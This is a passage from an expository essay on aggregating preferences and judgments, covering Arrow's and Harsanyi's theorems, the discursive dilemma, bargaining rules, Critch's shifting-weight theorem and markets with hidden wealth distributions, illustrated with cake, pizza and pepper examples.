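If the committee can settle how Omar's units compare with the others', it can add up the utilities and always get a ranking. It could also judge each site by how well the worst-off member does, as the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice suggests. But two observers who compared the members' utilities differently would attribute different utility functions to the same committee.

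Grades seem to avoid the problem if "good" means much the same to every member. Members grade each option as good, acceptable or poor, and the committee ranks the options by their median grade. This method meets Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades, and Arrow accepted late in life that his theorem did not cover this kind of voting. But the philosopher Michael Morreau showed that if people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

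The committee could also leave some pairs unranked. If it ranked one site above another only when all the members agreed, it would rank none of the three. Weakening transitivity instead is not much better. Allan Gibbard showed that if strict group preferences must be transitive but ties need not be, any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions has a set of oligarchs. They settle any question on which they all agree, and each of them can veto any strict preference.

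Suppose Mary and Nils are the oligarchs. They agree that B is better than C but disagree about A, so the group treats A as tied with both. A committee willing to swap tied options could move from B to A and then to C, which would leave both oligarchs worse off. It can avoid this by treating A as unranked against B and C and refusing to swap, but then its preferences are incomplete, and it may stay with whichever site it started with.

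### When judgments conflict

Maximising expected utility also requires consistent beliefs, which voting can fail to produce. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager give the example of a three-judge court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
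| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* and show that the problem is not limited to majority voting.

List and Pettit's theorem concerns groups of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation. Each member's judgments are complete (the member accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent, and closed under deduction, so anyone who accepts P and Q also accepts "P and Q". They prove that no rule for combining the members' judgments can always give the group judgments with these properties while meeting three conditions. The conditions are that the rule handles every possible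 combination of such judgments (universal domain), gives all members equal weight (anonymity), and treats all propositions alike, so that the group's judgment on each depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition (systematicity).

The court illustrates the proof if P is "there was a contract" and Q is "the contract was breached". Anonymity and systematicity together mean that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many members support it. P, Q and the negation of "P and Q" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", and it must then accept P, which follows from "P and Q" and which it has rejected. With an even number of members, the group can split equally over "P and Q", and it must then accept both that proposition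 and its negation or neither.

Systematicity is the most questionable condition, because people often think that some propositions are reasons for others and should count differently. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, go further and argue that the axioms List and Pettit use are neither natural descriptions of group judgments nor natural standards for them. That would weaken the theorem as an account of how groups must behave, but a group that votes on every question separately could still reach inconsistent judgments. Many groups vote this way without noticing, because the votes are months apart. In List and Pettit's example, a political party votes by majority in January to promise tax cuts and in June to promise more defence spending, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending.

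Some of the remedies resemble those for Arrow's theorem. If the judges can be lined up in a single order so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it, majority voting adopts the judgments of the median judge, which are consistent. The group can also require a larger majority. With k propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k prevents contradictions. For the court's three questions, that means more than two thirds, so all three judges would have to agree, and this court would reach no decision on any of the questions.

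### Can the group be an agent?

In their book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group can still be a rational agent if it gives up systematicity. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets out their argument in detail before attacking it. List and Pettit follow Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system is an agent if the best way to interpret its behaviour is to ascribe beliefs and desires to it and expect it to act on them rationally. On this view, the system can be made of anything, but its beliefs must be consistent and mostly true.

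A group can be consistent by voting on the premises and accepting whatever follows from the results. The court would then find the defendant liable, although two of its three judges disagree. A group's members can also look at the result of a first vote, notice the contradiction and discuss which judgment to revise before they vote again. List and Pettit describe these members as parts of a group mind that is reflecting on its own attitudes.

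They also argue that the group's attitudes are not reducible to its members'. Two courts whose judges hold identical opinions can reach opposite verdicts if one votes on the premises and the other on the conclusion. Deducing the verdict therefore requires knowing the voting procedure as well as the judges' opinions, but nothing else. This fits List's claim in *Group agency and social ontology* that group agency has individualistic foundations, and it makes the group's mind seem less mysterious than it sounds.

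Consistency reduces the group's responsiveness to its members, sometimes severely. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee thinks that a different one of these conditions fails, so every condition has majority support. If the company votes on each condition and acts on the results, it will give up the pay rise against the wishes of all three owners. Its judgments are consistent, but it has violated Arrow's requirement that a group follow its members' unanimous preferences.

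The group must also decide which propositions to treat as premises, and members may disagree. Some will start from the danger and the cost and work towards a decision. Others will be surest that the sacrifice would be wrong and will revise their view of the danger to match. Settling which propositions are premises only makes the group's judgments consistent. To have a utility function, the group must also rank outcomes, and Arrow's theorem still applies to that ranking.

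Moen objects that List and Pettit assume members vote sincerely. He imagines a committee that will give an academic tenure if and only if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher. One member thinks she is both, another thinks she is good only at research, and a third thinks she is good only at teaching. If they vote sincerely on each premise, she gets tenure. But the second member, who wants to refuse her, can vote against her research as well, and then she fails. If the committee votes directly on tenure instead, the second and third members can vote against it. If members care about the outcome, she is refused under either procedure, so their aims explain the result without supposing that the committee has a mind.

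Moen assumes the members know how the others will vote, but the second member does not need to know, because a vote against the candidate's research can never help the candidate get tenure. List and Pettit suggest two ways to make members prefer sincerity. Moen thinks neither would work, and that List and Pettit seem to admit this.

A stronger answer is that the committee is still consistent. In Moen's own example, the strategic votes produce a consistent set of judgments. An observer can ascribe those judgments to the committee, and claim that its choices fit a utility function, whatever its members' motives. This answer keeps group agency as a description but gives up much of its predictive value. The committee is now on record as judging the candidate a poor researcher, which two of its three members do not believe. If she is nominated for a research prize next year, an observer who relies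 on the committee's stated judgment will expect it to reject her, while one who has talked to the members will expect her to win.

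## Two agents who merge into one

Two agents could hand everything they own to a single successor that acts for both of them from then on, whereas the members of a committee keep their own aims and vote on each new question. Firms do this when they merge, and couples do it less completely when they marry. The successor can take account of how strongly each agent prefers one outcome to another, which the rankings in Arrow's theorem leave out. If both agents maximise expected utility, the standard answer in economics is that the successor should maximise a weighted sum of their utility functions.

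### Harsanyi's theorem

The answer comes from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. By then, followers of Pareto had discredited the idea that social welfare is the sum of people's utilities, because it assumed that we can measure and compare them. Abram Bergson had proposed replacing the sum with any function that suited a person's ethical or political values. Harsanyi showed that social welfare must be a sum if choices under uncertainty meet a few conditions.

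*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains Harsanyi's theorem with very little mathematics. The theorem assumes that the preferences of each member and of the group obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It also assumes ex-ante Pareto, which means that if every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group does too, and if some member also finds it strictly better, so does the group. For a group of two, Alice and Bob, there are then positive weights w and v such that the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of w × (Alice's utility) + v × (Bob's utility).

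The proof uses gambles to measure Alice's and Bob's utilities on von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale from 0 to 1. On the group's scale, 0 means both get their worst outcomes and 1 means both get their best. Suppose Alice gets a prize with utility a and Bob gets one with utility b. We want to know x, the group's utility for this outcome.

In a joint toss of a coin, heads gives Alice and Bob their prizes and tails gives both their worst outcomes. In a split toss, heads gives only Alice her prize, tails gives only Bob his, and the loser gets their worst outcome. Alice and Bob each have an even chance of their prize in either toss, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and the group must be too. The joint toss is worth x/2 to the group. The split toss is worth half the group's utility for "only Alice gets her prize" plus half its utility for "only Bob gets his". The two tosses are worth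 the same to the group, so x is the sum of those two utilities.

Alice's scale is defined so that her prize is exactly as good for her as a chance a of her best outcome. If Bob gets his worst outcome whatever happens, only Alice's outcome can vary, so the group must adopt her preferences. Its utility for "only Alice gets her prize" is therefore wa, where w is its utility for giving Alice her best outcome and Bob his worst. By the same reasoning, its utility for "only Bob gets his prize" is vb. Hence x = wa + vb.

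Ex-ante Pareto requires the group to be indifferent between the two tosses, and someone who dislikes inequality should object to this. The joint toss always treats Alice and Bob alike, while the split toss always leaves one of them with nothing. The proof also assumes that any outcome for one member can occur together with any outcome for the other. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on this assumption but did not state it until 1992. Other proofs avoid it, but then the weights may not be unique.

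The conditions do not determine the weights. The group could place "best for Alice, worst for Bob" anywhere between 0 and 1 on its scale, so a group with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 meets the conditions just as a group with equal weights does. The weights also depend on how we scale each member's utilities, as the committee's totals did. Harsanyi held that a group that meets his conditions acts as if it compared its members' utilities, even if nobody has a factual basis for the comparison. An observer who has chosen a scale for each member can therefore infer the weights from the group's choices.

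Amartya Sen objected that the theorem doesn't justify adding up well-being, because utility measured by gambles may not be proportional to well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, a group that weights its members' utilities equally will prefer two people with five units of well-being each to one with ten and one with none, although the total well-being is the same. This objection matters a great deal to a utilitarian, but less to the claim that a group's choices fit a utility function, since a weighted sum of square roots is still a utility function.

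### Sharing twelve cakes

Suppose Alice and Bob have 12 cakes to share, and each has a utility equal to the square root of the number of cakes they get. Either would be as happy with 3 cakes for certain as with a coin toss for all 12. Their successor puts a weight of w on Alice's utility and 1 on Bob's, so if Alice gets a cakes and Bob gets b, it maximises w√a + √b. Giving Alice slightly more cake increases this sum at a rate of w/(2√a), and giving Bob slightly more increases it at a rate of 1/(2√b). At the best split the two rates are equal, because otherwise the successor could increase the sum by moving some cake from one to the other. So √a = w√b, and Alice's and Bob's shares are in the ratio w² to 1.

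If their utilities are linear, so that each one's utility is the number of cakes they get, the successor maximises wa + b. It then gives every cake to Alice if w is greater than 1 and to Bob if w is less than 1.

| Alice's weight (Bob's is 1) | Square-root utilities: Alice, Bob | Linear utilities: Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4, 9.6 | 0, 12 |
| 0.9 | 5.4, 6.6 | 0, 12 |
| 1 | 6, 6 | any split |
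| 1.1 | 6.6, 5.4 | 12, 0 |
| 2 | 9.6, 2.4 | 12, 0 |

With square-root utilities, the claim that the pair maximises a weighted sum is easy to test. If an observer sees a split of 9.6 to 2.4, Alice's weight must be 2, so if the pair later has 20 cakes to share, she should get 16. With linear utilities, an observer who sees a split of 12 to 0 can infer only that her weight is at least 1.

The pair could also set the weights by rule. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* analyses one such rule, relative utilitarianism, which rescales each member's utility to run from 0 for the worst available outcome to 1 for the best, and then adds the results. With square-root utilities, this gives Alice and Bob equal weights and 6 cakes each. If a baker also offers Bob 48 cakes on condition that Alice gets none, the utility that counts as 1 for Bob doubles from √12 to √48, so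 his utility from any number of cakes counts for half as much as before. Alice's weight is now twice his, and the pair turns the baker down and splits the 12 cakes 9.6 to 2.4. Bob loses 3.6 cakes because of an offer the pair rejected, much as the removal of site C could change the committee's choice of library under Borda's method.

### Preferring a coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond (1967) raised the best-known objection to the theorem in a comment on Harsanyi's article. Suppose the group must give a cake that can't be cut to either Alice or Bob, and is indifferent between the two options. Many people think tossing a coin would be fairer than simply handing the cake to one of them. A group that maximises a weighted sum may toss a coin to break the tie, but it can't prefer the toss, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of two equal numbers. Anyone who thinks the group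 should prefer the toss must reject the independence axiom for groups.

Fair procedures sometimes have good effects that a weighted sum can include. For example, conscripts may have better morale if the army drafted them by a fair lottery. But if the group values the coin toss for its own sake, it has reason to keep tossing forever. Suppose Alice wins. The group can now give her the cake or toss again, and it has already shown that it would rather toss than give her the cake. It should therefore toss again, even if it has to give up a crumb of the cake each time.

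To stop tossing, the group must take account of the toss it has already held, which makes its choice path-dependent. We could restore the utility function by listing "Alice gets the cake after a fair toss" as a separate outcome. If we do so in advance, the addition is modest and lets us predict that the group will toss exactly once for each cake it can't divide.

### Merging once or bargaining every time

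A later, more general form of Diamond's complaint appears in the theory of *coalitional agency*, which holds that an agent is itself a coalition of smaller agents that cooperate and compete. Richard Ngo proposed the theory in his forum essay *Coalitional agency*, where he asks whether the goals of increasingly intelligent AI systems will converge on something simple. He argues that they may not, partly because agents often have reason to protect the goals they already have.

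On this view, weighted sums run into difficulty when Alice and Bob both value cake linearly. A successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities will give Alice all the cake, give Bob all of it, or be indifferent and change the entire division for the smallest bribe. None of these looks like a partnership that both would enter. They would probably want the successor to value fairness between their interests, but a weighted sum of their original functions cannot include a value that neither function contains.

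Defenders of the weighted sum reply with a geometrical argument. We can plot each possible agreement as a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. If the pair can use lotteries, the points fill a region without dents, and any agreement that allows no Pareto improvement lies on its outer edge. We can draw a straight line through such a point that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of the line gives a pair of weights, and no other agreement has a higher weighted sum under them. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017) proves this for complete plans of action. If two agents reach an agreement that allows no Pareto improvement, it therefore maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, even if they did not think of it that way.

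For the square-root utilities, the edge is a quarter of a circle, and each pair of weights picks out one point on it. For the linear utilities, the edge is a straight line from (12, 0) to (0, 12). Every split, including the even one, lies on that line, and equal weights make them all tie. Defenders add that we find the linear case disturbing only because we imagine Alice is like us and would be full after a few cakes. If Alice's utility were truly linear, she would be as happy with an even chance of 12 cakes as with 6 for certain, so she would accept a gamble beforehand and see nothing unfair in losing it.

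Insisting on fairness in each decision can also be wasteful. Suppose both utilities are linear, and on Monday the pair has 12 cakes that either can eat. On Tuesday they have enough flour for 12 of Alice's kind of cake or 6 of Bob's. If they divide each day's resources equally, Alice gets 6 + 6 = 12 cakes and Bob gets 6 + 3 = 9. Under a single agreement covering both days, Bob could take all of Monday's cakes and Alice all of Tuesday's flour, so that each gets 12 cakes and Bob gains 3 without Alice losing any. A successor would choose this plan if it gave Bob's utility a weight of 1 and Alice's any fixed weight between 0.5 and 1.

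However, by Monday evening Bob has eaten 12 cakes and has good reason to ask for a new agreement. If he still controls part of the flour, Alice can't rely on getting it, so the single agreement works only if neither of them can reopen it.

### What a merger requires

The agents also need to know what they are merging with. Suppose the successor adds up the utilities the agents report, with equal weights. If Alice's true utility is √a but she reports 2√a, she gets 9.6 cakes instead of 6. She might even make the report true by changing herself to care twice as much about cake. Some procedures don't depend on such reports. If Alice divides identical cakes into two piles and Bob chooses a pile, she can secure 6 cakes by making the piles equal, however strongly he claims to want more.

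Two computer programs might solve the problem of trust by building their successor together. Each would watch the construction, check that the new machine runs the agreed code, hand over its resources and shut down. This works if each program contains an explicit utility function that the other can read. It doesn't work for a neural network whose goals nobody can read from its code, and it doesn't stop a program from rewriting its utility function before negotiating to get a better deal.

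Human groups also merge more easily when outsiders can tell what their goals are. Companies merge fairly often, partly because share value gives each one something close to an explicit utility function. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because a royal family's interests stood in for those of the whole people, which were much harder to state. A democracy would find it harder to join such a union, since its citizens might not trust their current leader with the extra power.

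Most couples and alliances therefore stop short of a full merger. If one spouse handles the money and the other the children's schooling, neither gives up control, but their decisions will sometimes conflict when they haven't had time to talk. They lose some efficiency and may have no joint utility function. The geometrical argument is right about what two agents would do if they could make any binding agreement. It is much less informative about groups whose members must keep some power to protect themselves, which includes nearly all human groups.

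### The product rule

The Nash bargaining solution multiplies utilities instead of adding them, and gives each linear agent 6 cakes. We measure each member's utility relative to what he or she would get without an agreement, and choose the agreement with the highest product of expected utilities. If Alice and Bob would otherwise get nothing, the product is a × (12 − a), where a is the number of cakes Alice gets. This is 36 for an even split, 35 for a split of 7 to 5 and zero if one of them takes everything. If Alice could keep 4 cakes without an agreement, the product becomes (a − 4) × (12 − a), and she gets 8.

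*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) calls the product a "contractualist" alternative to the utilitarian sum, because it starts from what the parties could agree on. Using the product also doesn't require comparing utilities between people. If we multiply all of Alice's utilities by three, every product triples and the ranking of agreements stays the same. The agreement with the highest product also has the highest geometric average, which for two equal members is the square root of the product. If the members have unequal standing, we can raise Alice's utility to the power p and Bob's to the power 1 − p before multiplying. With linear utilities and p = 2/3, she gets 8 cakes and he gets 4.

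Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, argues for maximising the product of utilities as the point where two other rules agree. A utilitarian maximises the sum of utilities, and an egalitarian maximises the utility of the worst-off member. Both rules need a scale for each person's utility, and a bad choice of scale can make either rule absurd. The utilitarian rule gives everything to someone whose utilities are enormous numbers, and the egalitarian rule can give everything to someone whom almost nothing pleases. Garrabrant shows that some choice of scales always makes both rules recommend the same action, and that this action has the highest product.

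For example, suppose Alice's utility is the number of cakes she gets, a, and Bob's is the square root of the number he gets, b. The product a√b is highest when Alice gets 8 cakes and Bob gets 4. Now divide Alice's utilities by 8 and Bob's by 2, so that each gets a utility of 1 from this split. On these scales, the same split maximises both the sum a/8 + √b/2 and the utility of the worse-off member. Bob gets fewer cakes because he is more averse to risk, which seems a doubtful reason for a smaller share.

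In the same series of essays, Garrabrant accepts that the product rule violates the independence axiom, but argues for dropping the axiom rather than the rule. His example is a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job offer in California, which would suit him far better than either city. The numbers below fit this example.

| | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Product |
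|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If California were not an option, the couple would move to Boston. Suppose instead that there is an 80 per cent chance of the California job offer, and they must choose a fallback city in case it doesn't come. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice's expected utility is 2.2 and Bob's is 8.2, for a product of 18.04. With Boston, the figures are 2 and 8.8, for a product of 17.6. They choose Atlanta, since Bob already does so well in the likely case. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their preference between Boston and Atlanta, which the independence axiom forbids.

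This seems to expose the couple to a money pump. If the offer doesn't come, someone could charge them a cent to switch from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they keep to the plan they made when California was still possible. Critics answer that the couple could then be an ordinary expected utility maximiser, if each outcome includes whether the offer came. "Atlanta with no offer" would have a higher utility than "Boston with no offer".

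That description works for the 80 per cent case but fails when the probability changes. If the offer had a 1 per cent chance, the product would be about 3.3 with Atlanta as the fallback and 8.1 with Boston, so the couple would choose Boston. Their choice when no offer comes therefore depends on how likely the offer was, and no utility function over cities and job offers can represent that. They could be coherent by using the product once, when the chance was 80 per cent, to set weights that they keep for every later decision. If they apply the product rule afresh to each decision, they will sometimes be wasteful, as Alice and Bob were with the cakes on Monday and Tuesday.

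Another reply is that the couple has overlooked some options. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* points out that the product rule can miss a Pareto improvement when people can pay each other. Suppose each cake is worth one coin to Alice and three to Bob, and the rule has given them six cakes each. Bob could buy all of Alice's cakes for two coins each. Alice would receive 12 coins for cakes she values at 6, and Bob would pay 12 coins for cakes he values at 18. If payments are easy, a contract can give the cakes to whoever values them most and use payments to make the outcome fair. Garrabrant chose the example of where to live partly because it would be difficult to compensate someone for such a large decision.

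### Members who disagree about the facts

Suppose Alice and Bob no longer agree on every probability. Alice thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, and Bob thinks the chance is 20 per cent. Bob is indifferent to a bet on rain that affects only Alice's cakes, so by ex-ante Pareto the group must follow Alice and bet as if the chance were 80 per cent. For a bet that affects only Bob's cakes, it must use 20 per cent. No single probability fits both bets, so a group that maximises expected utility, and whose utilities don't depend on the weather, must ignore one of its members completely.

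Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a general theorem of this kind in 1979, for groups that combine their members' probabilities separately from their utilities. Philippe Mongin proved related results in 1995 without assuming this separation. Harsanyi's theorem therefore requires the members to share the same probabilities, which is rare in real groups and never happens in a whole society.

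Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler responded in 2004 by weakening the unanimity requirement, so that the group must respect unanimous preferences only when all members assign the same probabilities to the events that matter. Without this restriction, the group would have to respect spurious agreements, such as that of two men who agree to fight a duel only because they disagree about who is the better shot and each is sure that he will win. Under the weaker requirement, the group can maximise expected utility, using a weighted sum of its members' utilities and a weighted average of their probabilities. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Treutlein describes work with Caspar Oesterheld on a similar result in a different framework, which also restricts unanimity to propositions on which everyone agrees.

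Critch takes the opposite approach and lets the members bet. He considers two players who are building a machine to act for both. They know each other's beliefs but still disagree, and they want a policy that is Pareto optimal when each player judges it by his or her own probabilities. In his example, a robot is about to see a cake, and can give it to Alice, give it to Bob or cut it in half. Alice and Bob each have a utility of 30 for a whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10 per cent chance that it will look green, and Bob thinks the reverse.

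If the robot gives Alice's utility a fixed weight r and Bob's 1 − r, giving her the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r) and cutting it scores 20. The robot therefore cuts the cake if r is between one third and two thirds, gives it all to Alice if r is higher and gives it all to Bob if r is lower, with ties at the two boundaries. But if the robot gives the cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each player expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this to the 20 they would each get from cutting the cake, but no fixed value of r produces this policy. A group of the kind that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler describe, with equal weights and an averaged probability of one half, would also cut the cake.

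Which of these designs is better depends on who evaluates them. A judge who wants to protect people from their own mistakes might well refuse to let the players bet. But the players have to agree to build the robot, and neither has any reason to accept a design that both expect to be worse.

### Weights that follow predictions

Critch's main theorem describes every Pareto-optimal policy. Each player starts with a fixed weight. Before each action, the machine multiplies each player's initial weight by the probability that player gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given its past actions. For each possible action, it multiplies the result by the player's expected utility under that player's own beliefs, then adds the results for the two players. It takes the action with the highest total.

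Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, Alice gives rain a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.2. If it rains, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.2, or 4 to 1. With the same forecasts for the second day, more rain would make the ratio 16 to 1, and a dry day would return it to 1 to 1. If they share 12 cakes after the first day of rain and have square-root utilities, Alice gets about 11.3 and Bob about 0.7. Had the first day been dry, these shares would have been reversed. Before the first day, each expects a utility of about 2.86 from this arrangement, compared with 2.45 from 6 cakes for certain.

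The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes's rule, by which a person shifts belief towards the hypothesis that better predicted the evidence. Here it also shifts influence towards the player whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observes. Critch shows that the machine acts as if it were unsure whether Alice is right about how the world works and it ought to serve her, or Bob is right and it ought to serve him. When the players share beliefs, the observations don't change their influence, and the machine maximises Harsanyi's weighted sum.

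An observer who lists only cakes as outcomes would conclude that the machine has changed its preferences overnight. If the list includes the weather, the machine's whole plan fits a utility function that values Alice's cakes more highly when it rains. The machine still has no probability of its own for rain, because it bets on Alice's behalf as if the chance were 80 per cent and on Bob's as if it were 20 per cent. The observer therefore can't infer from its choices a single set of beliefs about the weather and a single set of values about cakes.

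Critch lists several problems that the theorem leaves open. A machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob also satisfies it, so the players still have to bargain over the starting weights. Each will compare the result with what they could get without a deal, and they may exaggerate their alternatives or misreport their beliefs. The shifting weights make the problem of trust worse. After ten rainy days with the same forecasts, Alice's weight would be about a million times Bob's, so he would gain a great deal by breaking the agreement.

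The theorem also assumes that the players have already learned what they can from each other. If Bob finds out that Alice has seen a weather forecast, he should change his estimate instead of betting against hers. He might give up some of his weight to see the forecast himself. The weights shift only over disagreements that remain after such exchanges.

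## A market of two traders

In a market, Alice and Bob keep their own property and agree to one exchange at a time. They don't have to trust a successor, but they give up the single set of weights it would have applied to every decision. Suppose they own 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms between them and trade one for the other. Alice's utility from p peppers and m mushrooms is ln p + 0.5 ln m, and Bob's is 0.5 ln p + ln m, where ln is the natural logarithm. Alice gains twice as much from 1 per cent more peppers as from 1 per cent more mushrooms, and the reverse is true for Bob.

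### Who owns what

A visitor offers the market 1 pepper for 1 mushroom. If Alice owns nearly everything, the extra pepper adds about 0.010 to her utility and the lost mushroom takes away about 0.005, so she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, the two amounts are reversed, so he refuses. No utility function over the market's total holdings can fit both cases, because it would have to rank 101 peppers and 99 mushrooms above 100 of each in the first case and below in the second.

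The distribution of wealth is a hidden state, because it affects the market's choices but doesn't appear in the totals. At any price, Alice wants to hold two thirds of her wealth in peppers and one third in mushrooms, and Bob wants the opposite. If Alice has a share s of the wealth, peppers make up 2s/3 + (1 − s)/3 = (1 + s)/3 of the total wealth and mushrooms make up (2 − s)/3. There are equal numbers of each, so a pepper is worth (1 + s)/(2 − s) mushrooms once Alice and Bob have finished trading.

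| Alice's share of wealth | Alice owns | Bob owns | Mushrooms a pepper is worth | Offer of 1 pepper for 1 mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.7 peppers, 81.8 mushrooms | 5.3 peppers, 18.2 mushrooms | 1.73 | Accept |
| 0.5 | 66.7 peppers, 33.3 mushrooms | 33.3 peppers, 66.7 mushrooms | 1.00 | Borderline |
| 0.1 | 18.2 peppers, 5.3 mushrooms | 81.8 peppers, 94.7 mushrooms | 0.58 | Refuse |

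Trade can change the hidden state. Suppose Alice and Bob start out equally rich, and the visitor gives 20 peppers for 5 mushrooms in the morning and 20 mushrooms for 5 peppers in the afternoon. Either of them would gladly make both deals, and the market ends up with 115 of each good whoever does. But if Alice made the deals, a pepper is now worth about 1.1 mushrooms and the market will accept the one-for-one offer. If Bob made them, a pepper is worth about 0.9 mushrooms and the market will refuse. This is path dependence, since the totals are the same either way.

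Even so, nobody can run a money pump on this market. Alice and Bob each refuse any trade that would make them worse off, so after any series of accepted trades both are at least as well off as before. Suppose such a series left the market with its original goods minus one pepper. Returning the pepper to Alice would restore the original totals and make her better off than she was at the start, with Bob no worse off. Alice and Bob could have reached that allocation by trading with each other, but they had already made every trade that would help one without hurting the other. So no such series can exist, and a market can resist every money pump without having a utility function over its total holdings.

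### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Someone could object that total holdings are the wrong list of outcomes. A market can reasonably treat "Alice gains a pepper and loses a mushroom" differently from "Bob gains a pepper and loses a mushroom". If the outcomes specify who owns what, they include the hidden state, and the contradiction disappears. We can also write this list before looking at the market's behaviour, so we aren't fitting the outcomes to its choices.

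On the longer list, however, the market's preferences are incomplete. Neither Alice nor Bob will give the other goods for nothing, so the market never moves between a distribution in which Alice is rich and one in which Bob is.

A committee has preferences of this kind if every member can veto a change. Suppose Alice and Bob are sharing a pizza and have the following utilities for the toppings.

| Topping | Alice | Bob |
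|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |

Alice and Bob will swap mushroom for pepperoni, because both prefer pepperoni. Alice vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Bob vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. We can't treat these vetoes as ties. If anchovy tied with both mushroom and pepperoni, those two would have to tie with each other, but the pair prefers pepperoni, so no utility function over toppings fits their choices.

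The pair still never goes round in a circle, and this connection between vetoes and consistency is general. Any transitive preferences without cycles over a finite list, even if they leave many pairs of options unranked, match the unanimous decisions of some possible committee. Each member has a ranking, and the committee counts one option as better than another only when every member agrees. The smallest such committee has one member if the preferences are complete and two in the pizza example. Mathematicians call this number the order dimension of the preferences.

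The result describes only how a system behaves, not what is inside it. A woman who prefers to keep whichever of two jobs she has behaves like a committee with vetoes, but that doesn't mean she contains two people who disagree. We know the market's members exist because we can talk to them.

### When one consumer can stand in for a market

Economists have for much longer asked a narrower question about markets, which is whether one imagined buyer with all the money could make the same purchases as the market at every price. Such a buyer is called a representative consumer. Alice and Bob's market has one if Alice's share of income is fixed at s. The market then spends (1 + s)/3 of its income on peppers whatever they cost, and so does a single consumer with the utility function ((1 + s)/3) ln p + ((2 − s)/3) ln m. An observer who knows that incomes are equal and fixed can predict that half of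 all spending will go on peppers, even at prices that have never occurred in the market, and any other share would disprove the claim that the market behaves like this consumer.

Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, trace the general result to Edmund Eisenberg. He proved in 1961 that a representative consumer exists for any fixed incomes if everyone's preferences are homothetic, meaning that, at given prices, a person who becomes twice as rich buys twice as much of everything. To find the representative consumer's utility for a basket of goods, we divide the basket among the members to maximise the product of their utilities, each raised to the power of that member's share of income. The product rule for bargaining has the same form, but weights members by standing instead of income.

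Maximising that product for every possible basket is laborious. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev found a shorter method that uses each consumer's expenditure function, the lowest cost of reaching one unit of utility at given prices. They take the logarithm of each consumer's function and average the results, weighted by income. If a pepper costs a and a mushroom costs b, Alice's logarithm is (2/3) ln a + (1/3) ln b plus a constant, and Bob's is the same with the fractions swapped. In the weighted average, the coefficient of ln a is (1 + s)/3, which is the share of the market's spending that goes to peppers.

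The imagined buyer may have tastes that nobody in the market shares. Ann spends all 80 of her coins on bread, and Bob spends all 20 of his on wine. Together they behave like one person who always spends 80% of their money on bread and 20% on wine, a mixture that neither Ann nor Bob would buy.

The economist W. M. Gorman wanted a representative consumer who would stay the same when incomes changed hands. He required an extra coin to lead to the same extra purchases whoever receives it. In symbols, a person's demand must equal a(prices) + b(prices) × income, where a may differ between people but b may not. Alice and the mushroom-loving Bob do not meet this condition, because she spends two thirds of an extra coin on peppers and he spends one third.

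Suppose instead that Alice always buys 6 peppers first, Bob always buys 6 mushrooms first, and each then divides any remaining money equally between the two goods. Everything costs one coin. With 20 coins each, Alice buys 13 peppers and 7 mushrooms, and Bob buys 7 peppers and 13 mushrooms. If we take 10 coins from Alice and give them to Bob, she buys 8 peppers and 2 mushrooms, and he buys 12 peppers and 18 mushrooms. Together they buy 20 of each in both cases. But if Alice has only 4 coins and Bob has 36, she can't afford her 6 peppers, and together they buy 19 peppers and 21 mushrooms.

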